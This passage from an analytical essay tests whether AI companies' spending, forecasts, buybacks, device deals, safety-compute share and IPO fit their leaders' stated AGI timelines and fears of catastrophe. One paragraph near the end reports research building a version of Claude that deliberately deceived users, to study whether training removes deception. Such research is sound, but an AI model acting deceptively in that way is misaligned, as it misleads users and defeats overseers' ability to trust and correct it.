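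The project might also be unusually profitable if AGI comes late, for example because competitors bet everything on early AGI and ran out of money. Suppose it earns 20 a year for the first five years, and more after that if AGI hasn't arrived. To break even without any residual value, it would have to earn about 112 in each of the last five years, more than five times its normal income. There is only a one-in-three chance that the first five years pass without AGI.

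Shorter projects lose much less value. A three-year project that would also be worth 134 without AGI is worth 88 if the yearly chance of AGI is 20%, and it needs a residual value of only about 25%. A company that expects AGI soon can therefore defend a new subscription plan much more easily than a ten-year product.

#### What if interest rates rise?

The example uses the same 8% discount rate before and after AGI, which favors the project. If AGI raised interest rates, income earned afterwards would be worth less, as with the assets in the last section. At a rate of 16%, which that section paired with 15% growth, the project would need a residual value of 76%.

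*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a more extreme case, in which people save before an AI breakthrough of uncertain date, partly because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. If growth rises to 30% a year after the breakthrough, interest rates settle at about 35%. The project would then need a residual value of 126%, so it would have to earn more after AGI than before. A company could still gain from having borrowed at a fixed rate, but it could make that gain without building the project.

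#### What if AGI keeps not arriving?

If AGI has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year, its median arrival date is always about three years away, however long one has waited. Real forecasters should learn something from each year without AGI. In *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021), a firm doesn't know what a breakthrough will require, and it grows more pessimistic each time conditions reach a new high without one.

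Suppose a company thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 40% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. The ten-year project is now worth about 65. After three years without AGI, the company would put the chance that AGI is easy at 20%, and the same project started then would be worth 89. After six years without AGI, it would be worth 101 and the company could build it.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can be a reason to put off a long project. A company would lose little by waiting if it could build the project just as well in 2032. A project that takes years of preparation, such as a new type of chip, is harder to postpone.

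### How large can a hedge be?

The company's shareholders may not want it to hedge at all, because they can do so themselves. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households buy AI shares to protect themselves against an AI takeoff that would shift income to the owners of AI, and this demand raises the price of the shares. The protection is incomplete because founders and other private owners hold part of the AI capital. This hedge pays off if AGI comes early, whereas companies claim to be hedging against AGI coming late. An investor who holds Anthropic shares in case AGI comes early can also buy supermarket shares in case it comes late.

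A company has a better reason to hedge if AGI arriving late would bankrupt it or cut off its funding, because its shareholders can't fix that by changing their own portfolios. This justifies only enough ordinary business to keep the company alive until AGI arrives.

The stated probabilities suggest a limit too. Suppose a company divides its budget between projects that pay only if AGI is early and projects that pay only if it is late. It puts a share *h* into the late projects, and the chance of a late AGI is *L*. Each dollar returns *a* in the early case or *b* in the late one. If the company values every doubling of its wealth equally, it should choose *h* to maximise

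*L* ln(*bh*) + (1 − *L*) ln(*a*(1 − *h*)).

The best choice satisfies *L*/*h* = (1 − *L*)/(1 − *h*), so *h* = *L*. The returns *a* and *b* drop out because a better return makes each dollar of the hedge more useful but also means the company needs fewer of them. A company that thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives late should put 10% of its budget into projects that pay off only if it does.

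A more cautious company would hedge more. The third column below assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth half as much as the one before, and that both kinds of project pay equally well. The last column shows how much more a late project must pay than an early one to be worth funding at all, for a company that cares only about the average result.

| Chance of a late AGI | Hedge, as a share of the budget | Hedge of a more cautious company | Payoff needed if only the average matters |
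| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 33% | 33% | 41% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 9 times |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 99 times |

If a leader thinks AGI will probably come early, and short and long projects pay equally well, caution alone can't justify spending more than half of the budget on long projects. A leader who says he is 90% sure of AGI within ten years could therefore defend spending a tenth of the budget, or perhaps a quarter, on projects that need more than ten years. If he spent 60% on them, he would need to explain why they pay so differently from shorter projects, or concede that his budget doesn't match his forecast.

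Only spending that depends on a late date counts towards the limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as safety and evaluation work that can grow with AI's capabilities. These don't count towards the limit, and neither does a coding tool that earns money now and helps to build the next model. But a company should count the hedges it already has. Alphabet's search business will keep earning if AGI is late, so Alphabet needs a new hedge much less than Anthropic does.

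Long compute contracts are a poor hedge. If AGI is late because progress has stalled, demand for compute may also be lower than expected, but the company still owes the same payments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) also notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may end up with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. The contracts do better if AGI is late but demand for less capable AI keeps growing.

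Even so, the size of Anthropic's longest commitments doesn't clearly contradict Amodei's probabilities, even on the harsh assumption that everything Anthropic pays for after 2030 becomes useless once powerful AI exists. Discounted at 8%, the payments due after 2030 make up about a third of the present value of its $900.9 billion in commitments if they are spread evenly to 2045, or about 40% if they all fall due by 2036. If powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year from February 2026, the probability that it hasn't arrived by the start of 2031 is also about a third. The commitments are therefore near the limit for an ordinary hedger and within it for a more cautious one, although each lease would still have to earn enough to be worth its rent if powerful AI arrives late.

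## Which actions remain hard to reconcile with the stated beliefs?

Defenders of the companies can use several of the five replies at once, as long as the replies don't contradict each other. For example, a company that says it needs a product because money is short can't also say it has ample money for a 20-year lease, unless its position has changed in between.

### Can the replies be held together?

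The most obvious difficulty is that Anthropic describes its funds as limited while holding a large amount of money. It told investors that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), yet it held $131.7 billion at the end of June. Both can be true if Anthropic is planning for future spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year and Anthropic had no revenue, the roughly $249 billion it had after its November share sales would last about a year and a half.

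So Anthropic can have plenty of money now and still expect to run short in 2028. But an expected shortage is no reason to start a product that repays its cost in 2033, because the product would use up money just before Anthropic needed it most. The shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic would economise on anything that costs a few billion dollars today.

The companies' restraint is harder to reconcile with their race to release new models. Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in June while it prepared to sell shares, according to Fortune (2026). In September it released a new version of its Opus model, ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The week after the Opus release, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Altman also signalled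 that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

In November the research group METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Most of that year came before Amodei's appeal, so the speed-up isn't evidence that he ignored his own advice. (Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes METR's conclusion hard for others to check.)

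The two claims are compatible if competitors set a minimum pace and a company with a small lead can accept a delay of a few weeks. But a company can't say that its rivals leave it no choice whenever it expands, and also take credit for choosing freely whenever it holds back, unless it says how much of its lead it is willing to give up. None of the companies has done so.

Slow adoption and rapid disruption are compatible if the lag is a year or two. In the slowest case Amodei described to Patel, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of larger economic disruption than earlier technologies caused, and has committed $200 million to studying it with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks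 to humanity*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says self-improving AI could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", so slow institutions are part of the company's worry. But a lag this short can't justify a product that needs ordinary customers in 2036.

The last pair of beliefs is that capital lasts and that it quickly becomes obsolete. A company that depreciates $100 billion of chips evenly over six years still values them at $50 billion after three. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, they would sell for about $34 billion by then. The two figures are compatible because a chip can stay useful to its owner after its resale price has fallen. But a company that expects AGI to design much better chips can't also defend a ten-year commitment to today's chips by saying that compute holds its value. It can consistently sign long leases for buildings and power and short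 ones for chips. Anthropic's non-cancellable five-year chip leases are therefore harder to defend on this ground than its 20-year agreements, if those are mainly for sites.

All four pairs can be reconciled, but in each case the reconciled version excuses less than the two replies seemed to excuse separately.

### What the companies forecast to investors

In 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027. OpenAI expected revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029 and no profit before then. Critics thought Anthropic's forecast was too low for a company that expected a data centre full of geniuses by 2027, since it was only about a seventh of Microsoft's annual revenue at the time, which was about $250 billion.

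The forecasts predicted even ordinary sales poorly. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. With another $17.0 billion in the third quarter, its total for the year was within about $1 billion of its 2027 forecast by the end of September and must have passed it in October. A moderate forecast from a company growing this fast is weak evidence that its leaders expect a normal world.

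Anthropic's expected date for profits is even less informative. In December 2025 the company was on course to break even in two years, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). When Patel asked about the plan to be profitable from 2028, Amodei said that it was the company's best attempt at a very uncertain forecast and that profits could come in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made an operating profit in spring 2026, then lost money again over the summer. If profit mostly depends on whether a company has over- or underestimated demand, as Amodei argues, then expecting it in 2028 is consistent with expecting powerful AI in 2028.

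Anthropic's leaders also expect research costs to fall from almost all of its revenue to 65% in the coming years, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. But 65% of $200 billion in revenue is $130 billion, more than three times what Anthropic now spends each year on compute for all purposes, so the smaller share doesn't suggest that the company is losing interest in the race.

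OpenAI's newer forecasts are more ambitious than its old ones. It plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030 and expects a cash shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If the two forecasts cover the same spending, OpenAI expects revenue to exceed its other costs by $578 billion, or about $116 billion a year. Although enormous for an ordinary software company, that amount would be modest for one that had automated its own research in March 2028 and expected AGI soon afterwards.

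Whether such a forecast is honest depends on whether it is meant to give the most likely revenue or the average. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance of $110 billion in revenue in 2029 and a 40% chance that AGI raises it to $1 trillion. The most likely figure is $110 billion, but the average is $466 billion. The company could reasonably give investors the lower number as its main case. If the chance of the AGI case rose above 50%, the most likely figure would be $1 trillion, and the company could no longer justify the lower number as the most likely outcome.

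Given Amodei's dates, the chance that AI has both reached his threshold and brought in the resulting revenue doesn't clearly exceed 50% until around 2030. A moderate forecast for 2027 or 2028 is consistent with his beliefs, but a moderate forecast for 2032 wouldn't be. OpenAI hasn't given a date for AGI, so its forecasts are coherent only if adoption takes until after 2030 or if OpenAI deliberately left AGI out of them.

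#### Do companies keep forecasts low because investors wouldn't believe them?

Some defenders of short timelines think OpenAI expects much more revenue than it forecasts, but leaves out the best years because investors wouldn't take them seriously. This is plausible, because a company that earns $200 billion looks well run if it promised $100 billion, but will struggle to raise money again if it promised $1 trillion.

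If this defence is true, however, OpenAI's leaders give investors a figure they think is too low while telling the public that AI will soon transform the world. Both audiences then have to wonder how much the leaders adjust what they say to suit the listener. Leaders have reasons to make AGI sound close to recruits and governments, just as they have reasons to make revenue sound moderate to investors. A defender who says the investor forecasts aren't sincere can't expect people to accept the AGI forecasts simply because the leaders made them.

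A forecast that management privately thinks is far too low could also harm shareholders. An employee who sold her shares because of it would have a fair complaint. The company could avoid this problem by labelling the forecast as one that assumes no AGI and explaining how AGI would change it. Presenting the low figure as a best estimate would contradict what the leaders say elsewhere, even if their private beliefs were consistent.

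Anthropic passed its 2027 forecast early, but that doesn't show that it set the forecast low on purpose. In February 2026 Amodei expected growth to slow somewhat during the year, but it sped up, so he may have underestimated the company.

### Consumer devices

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive, in an all-share deal that valued it at about $6.5 billion. Consumer hardware fits badly with a short AGI timeline because the company has to design a device, manufacture it and persuade people to carry it before earning much from it.

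If OpenAI makes $100 on each device after all other costs, it would have to sell 65 million to recover the $6.5 billion purchase price. Apple needed a little over three years to sell that many iPhones after the 2007 launch. Even at that pace, which is optimistic for any new product, a device launched in 2027 would not earn back the purchase price until 2030, about two years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

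Because OpenAI paid in shares, the deal took no cash away from compute. But a leader who expects AGI to make his company far more valuable should be reluctant to pay that way. OpenAI's valuation has more than quadrupled since the deal, so the shares it gave up now look much more expensive.

A better defence is that people will still need some way to talk to an AGI, and whoever makes the device they use won't depend on Apple or Google to reach them, so the device might earn more after AGI than before. OpenAI's purchase fits a short timeline only if people keep buying hardware and a rival with its own AGI couldn't quickly design and build something better. Brands and manufacturing contracts offer some protection against such a rival, but probably not for ten years.

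Meta has spent much more on devices. Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, made an operating loss of about $19 billion in 2025. That same year, Zuckerberg said that Meta should prepare for superintelligence to arrive in as little as three years. In a letter that July, he at least stated the assumption this spending depends on, which is that personal devices such as glasses would become people's main computers because they could see and hear what their owners did.

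Even if he is wrong about that, the glasses might count as a hedge. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, so the Reality Labs loss was about a fifth of the two combined. Under the simplest rule for hedging, which is to split spending in proportion to the odds, Zuckerberg could justify that share if he saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence coming late. His remark about three years and five was about what Meta should be ready for and gave no odds, so the spending doesn't contradict it.

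### Dividends and buybacks

In April 2024, Alphabet announced its first dividend and authorised $70 billion of share buybacks. A year later it raised the dividend by 5% and authorised another $70 billion of buybacks. Each buyback programme was larger than the company's capital expenditure in 2024, which was about $53 billion. Returning this much cash seems to imply that Alphabet has no better use for it, which would be odd if the company is close to building the most valuable technology in history.

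Dividends and buybacks imply different things, though. Suppose a company has 100 shares, $1,000 in cash and a business worth $9,000, so each share is worth $100. AGI would triple the value of the business, which would otherwise stay the same. The company can keep the cash, pay it out as a dividend of $10 per share, or buy back ten shares at $100 each.

| What the company does with $1,000 | Value per remaining share without AGI | Value per remaining share with AGI |
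| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it | $100 | $280 |
| Pays a dividend (including the $10 received) | $100 | $280 |
| Buys back ten shares | $100 | $300 |

If the company's leaders expect AGI and the share price doesn't reflect that, buying back shares benefits everyone who keeps theirs. Spending the $1,000 on compute is better only if the compute more than triples in value when AGI arrives and keeps its value otherwise. So a believer might well choose the buyback, especially when chips and power are so scarce that more money wouldn't buy many more of them.

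Alphabet's later behaviour makes this flattering explanation unlikely. It was selling new shares in June 2026, around the time Hassabis was moving his predicted date for AGI earlier. A company that thought the market was underestimating AGI would have wanted to buy its own shares instead. The obvious explanation is that Alphabet had more cash than it could use in 2024 and less than it wanted in 2026.

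Alphabet's dividend is too small to matter much. At the 2025 rate of 84 cents a year on about 12 billion shares, it comes to roughly $10 billion, or a twentieth of the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. That would pay for between 0.7 and 1 gigawatt of data centres for a year at the price Amodei gave. Boards also hate to cut dividends because shareholders see cuts as a sign of trouble. The payouts of 2024 and 2025 are consistent with a short timeline if extra money couldn't have bought useful compute at the time. But one would expect the same payouts from a board that hadn't thought about AGI at all, and Hassabis doesn't set the dividend.

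Anthropic's dividend policy is consistent with a belief in short timelines. Mowshowitz discusses it under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends". But fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so the policy is only faint evidence that Anthropic expects AGI soon.

### Why teach an AI to use Excel?

AI companies pay for training tasks in which a model practises using particular software and receives a reward when it succeeds. Patel asked Amodei why anyone needed these. A capable new employee learns unfamiliar messaging software on the job, and an AGI should be able to do the same. If AGI is a year or two away, building practice versions of Excel, PowerPoint and Slack by hand looks like a waste of effort. Patel also raised a deeper worry, drawn loosely from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that having to build in each skill suggests the models cannot learn as people do.

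Amodei replied that the practice tasks aren't meant to cover every skill. He compared them with the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 didn't do well on other kinds of writing because it had learned from a narrow collection of fiction. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern roughly as a statistician would. Practice tasks began with maths competitions and moved on to code, and Amodei expects models to start generalising in the same way once the tasks are varied enough.

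He conceded that it is puzzling how much data the models need, since no human reads trillions of words. His tentative answer is that training partly serves the purpose that evolution served for the human brain, while learning on the job happens when a trained model reads a long document or conversation. He was also slightly less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, although he said skills were already spreading from tasks with clear answers to these.

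Amodei's reply depends on whether the skills carry over to other software. One could test this by training a model on spreadsheets and presentations, then trying it on accounting software it had never seen. If it improved only on the programs it had practised, the tasks would be evidence that general learning was further away than he thinks.

The tasks are still easy to defend financially whichever way that test turned out. Customers will pay for a model that is good at Excel as soon as it is released. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new system makes the practice tasks unnecessary, a set of tasks that earns its return evenly over a year would keep about 90% of its expected value. So building them is consistent with a short timeline, though it is poor evidence that AGI will come from this kind of training.

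### A different test: fear of catastrophe

Critics also accuse the companies of not believing their own warnings about danger. This requires a separate test from whether a company's actions fit its leader's date for AGI, because when someone expects AGI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and thinks it perfectly safe could spend little on safety without contradicting their beliefs.

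The two tests are connected because a company's timeline affects how slowly it can start on safety. If a company fears AGI but expects it in 2060, it has decades to do the work, so a small effort today is much easier to excuse than it would be if the company expected AGI in two years.

Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. The State of AI reports that he has also written that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

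### How much goes to safety?

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic described these figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic also said that some safety research needs clever people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

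Others have proposed or promised much more than 6%, though the percentages measure different things. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. That same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Whether it is too low for someone with Amodei's fears depends on how much good more spending would do. Gan calculates that at least 73% of one leading lab's compute spending goes on something other than serving paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic and all of that spending counts as AI research, safety gets about 4.4% of the lab's total compute spending, or $1.75 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion when trading began. Counting only the shareholders'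 money, doubling safety compute for a year would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company by 0.09 percentage points.

Compute is scarce, so its true cost may be higher than its price. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used for customers brought in more than $5. If doubling the safety share meant giving up about $9 billion of sales, it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.44 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is still a small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 10% to 25%, and the calculation counts only the effects on shareholders.

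Gan's model suggests the improvement could be much larger. It begins with a lab that puts 50% of its compute into making AI more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety. Customers then give up about two months' worth of their normal services over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the lab uses that compute for safety instead. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial risk is higher. The lab does relatively more of this safety work early in the period because knowledge gained then reduces every later danger.

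Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario built from people's judgements about risk, not measured probabilities. His model also assumes that more safety compute produces useful knowledge, which someone defending the 6% might deny. He also finds that a lab that uses so little of its compute for customers should first take more compute for safety from capability research, so it needn't lose sales.

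Anthropic's older answer is that safety research requires powerful models. In 2023 Hubinger was building a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to find out whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes this as the paradox at the heart of the company. The answer is partly reasonable, since nobody can test for skilled deception in a model too weak to deceive. But if all capability work counts as safety work, any budget would be consistent with a fear of catastrophe.

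Anthropic could also argue that if a careless rival would otherwise reach AGI first, compute used to stay ahead might reduce the danger more than the same compute used for safety. To make this argument, Anthropic would have to believe that its lead makes a real difference and that it will use the lead carefully.

The 6% figure is therefore consistent with Amodei's stated fear only if we assume that more compute would improve safety very little, or that it would improve safety less than staying ahead does. Anthropic could publish its reasons for believing either. A shortage of money isn't a plausible explanation, because the company had $131.7 billion in June. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a number that critics can use against it, and the figure covers one week in July, which may not be typical.

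### A normal company that might end the world

Anthropic's prospectus describes customers, leases and share classes, and also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

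Anthropic writes less about extinction than the page count suggests. Most of the section covers matters such as hackers, lawsuits and losing key staff. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

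Anthropic is open with shareholders about what it expects from the technology. Its IPO pitch describes "Powerful AI" that can exceed top human experts in nearly every cognitive field and run for weeks with little human help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. That is close to what Amodei says in public, so investors who read the pitch should know what kind of company they are buying into.

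Selling shares in such a company isn't a contradiction either. Extinction is an unusual financial risk because it gives nobody a reason to buy a different share. If AI kills everyone, investors in other companies will be no better off. For shareholders, the more important dangers are those that would harm the company but spare the rest of the economy, such as an accident followed by lawsuits and strict new laws. Anthropic warns about these too, and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a large enough disaster.

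The warning is also weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid. The State of AI argues that the company could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to put the risk in a filing that its officers and directors sign. A false statement in the filing would have more serious consequences, but leaving out a risk that senior staff had discussed in public would also have been dangerous. Lawyers would probably have insisted on including it even if Amodei privately thought the chance was one in a million.

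The harder objection to answer is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought shares, while shareholders can lose only what they invested. People make similar complaints about ordinary companies that pollute or sell dangerous products, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, so it isn't enough for the gamble to be good for investors.

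To meet the standard, Anthropic has to believe that the world is safer with it at the frontier than without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic stops and 18% if it continues. Continuing would then be the right choice, even though the company would be building something it thinks has an 18% chance of killing everyone. If the figures were reversed, every successful year would make catastrophe more likely. Nobody can measure either number, and some of Anthropic's own admissions count against that belief. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company told investors its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, and that AI could progress faster than it can evaluate and safeguard new models.

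### The verdicts

In the table below, "yes" means a reply gives a company with a short timeline a good reason for the action, and "partly" means the reason is too weak to justify the action by itself. The last three rows test leaders' statements about danger rather than their timelines.

| Action | Funding compute | Competition | Slow adoption | Lasting capital | Hedging | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
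| Anthropic expects profits from 2028 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Coherent |
| OpenAI forecasts moderate revenue to 2030 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Coherent only if adoption takes until after 2030 or the forecast leaves AGI out |
| A company presents a deliberately low forecast as its best estimate (suspected, not shown) | Partly | No | No | No | No | Incoherent with its public statements |
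| OpenAI buys a device company | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Coherent only if people still buy its hardware after AGI |
| Meta loses $19 billion a year on headsets and glasses | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Coherent, on an assumption Zuckerberg has stated |
| Alphabet pays dividends and buys back shares | No | No | No | Partly | No | Coherent only if more cash couldn't have bought useful compute |
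| Companies build training tasks for office software | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Coherent |
| Anthropic calls for a slower pace but keeps releasing models | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Coherent if its rivals would not slow down too |
| Anthropic gives safety 6% of its research compute | No | Partly | No | No | No | Coherent only if more compute would add little safety or staying ahead adds more; incoherent if the reason is lack of money |
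| Anthropic sells shares while warning of extinction | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Coherent only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier |
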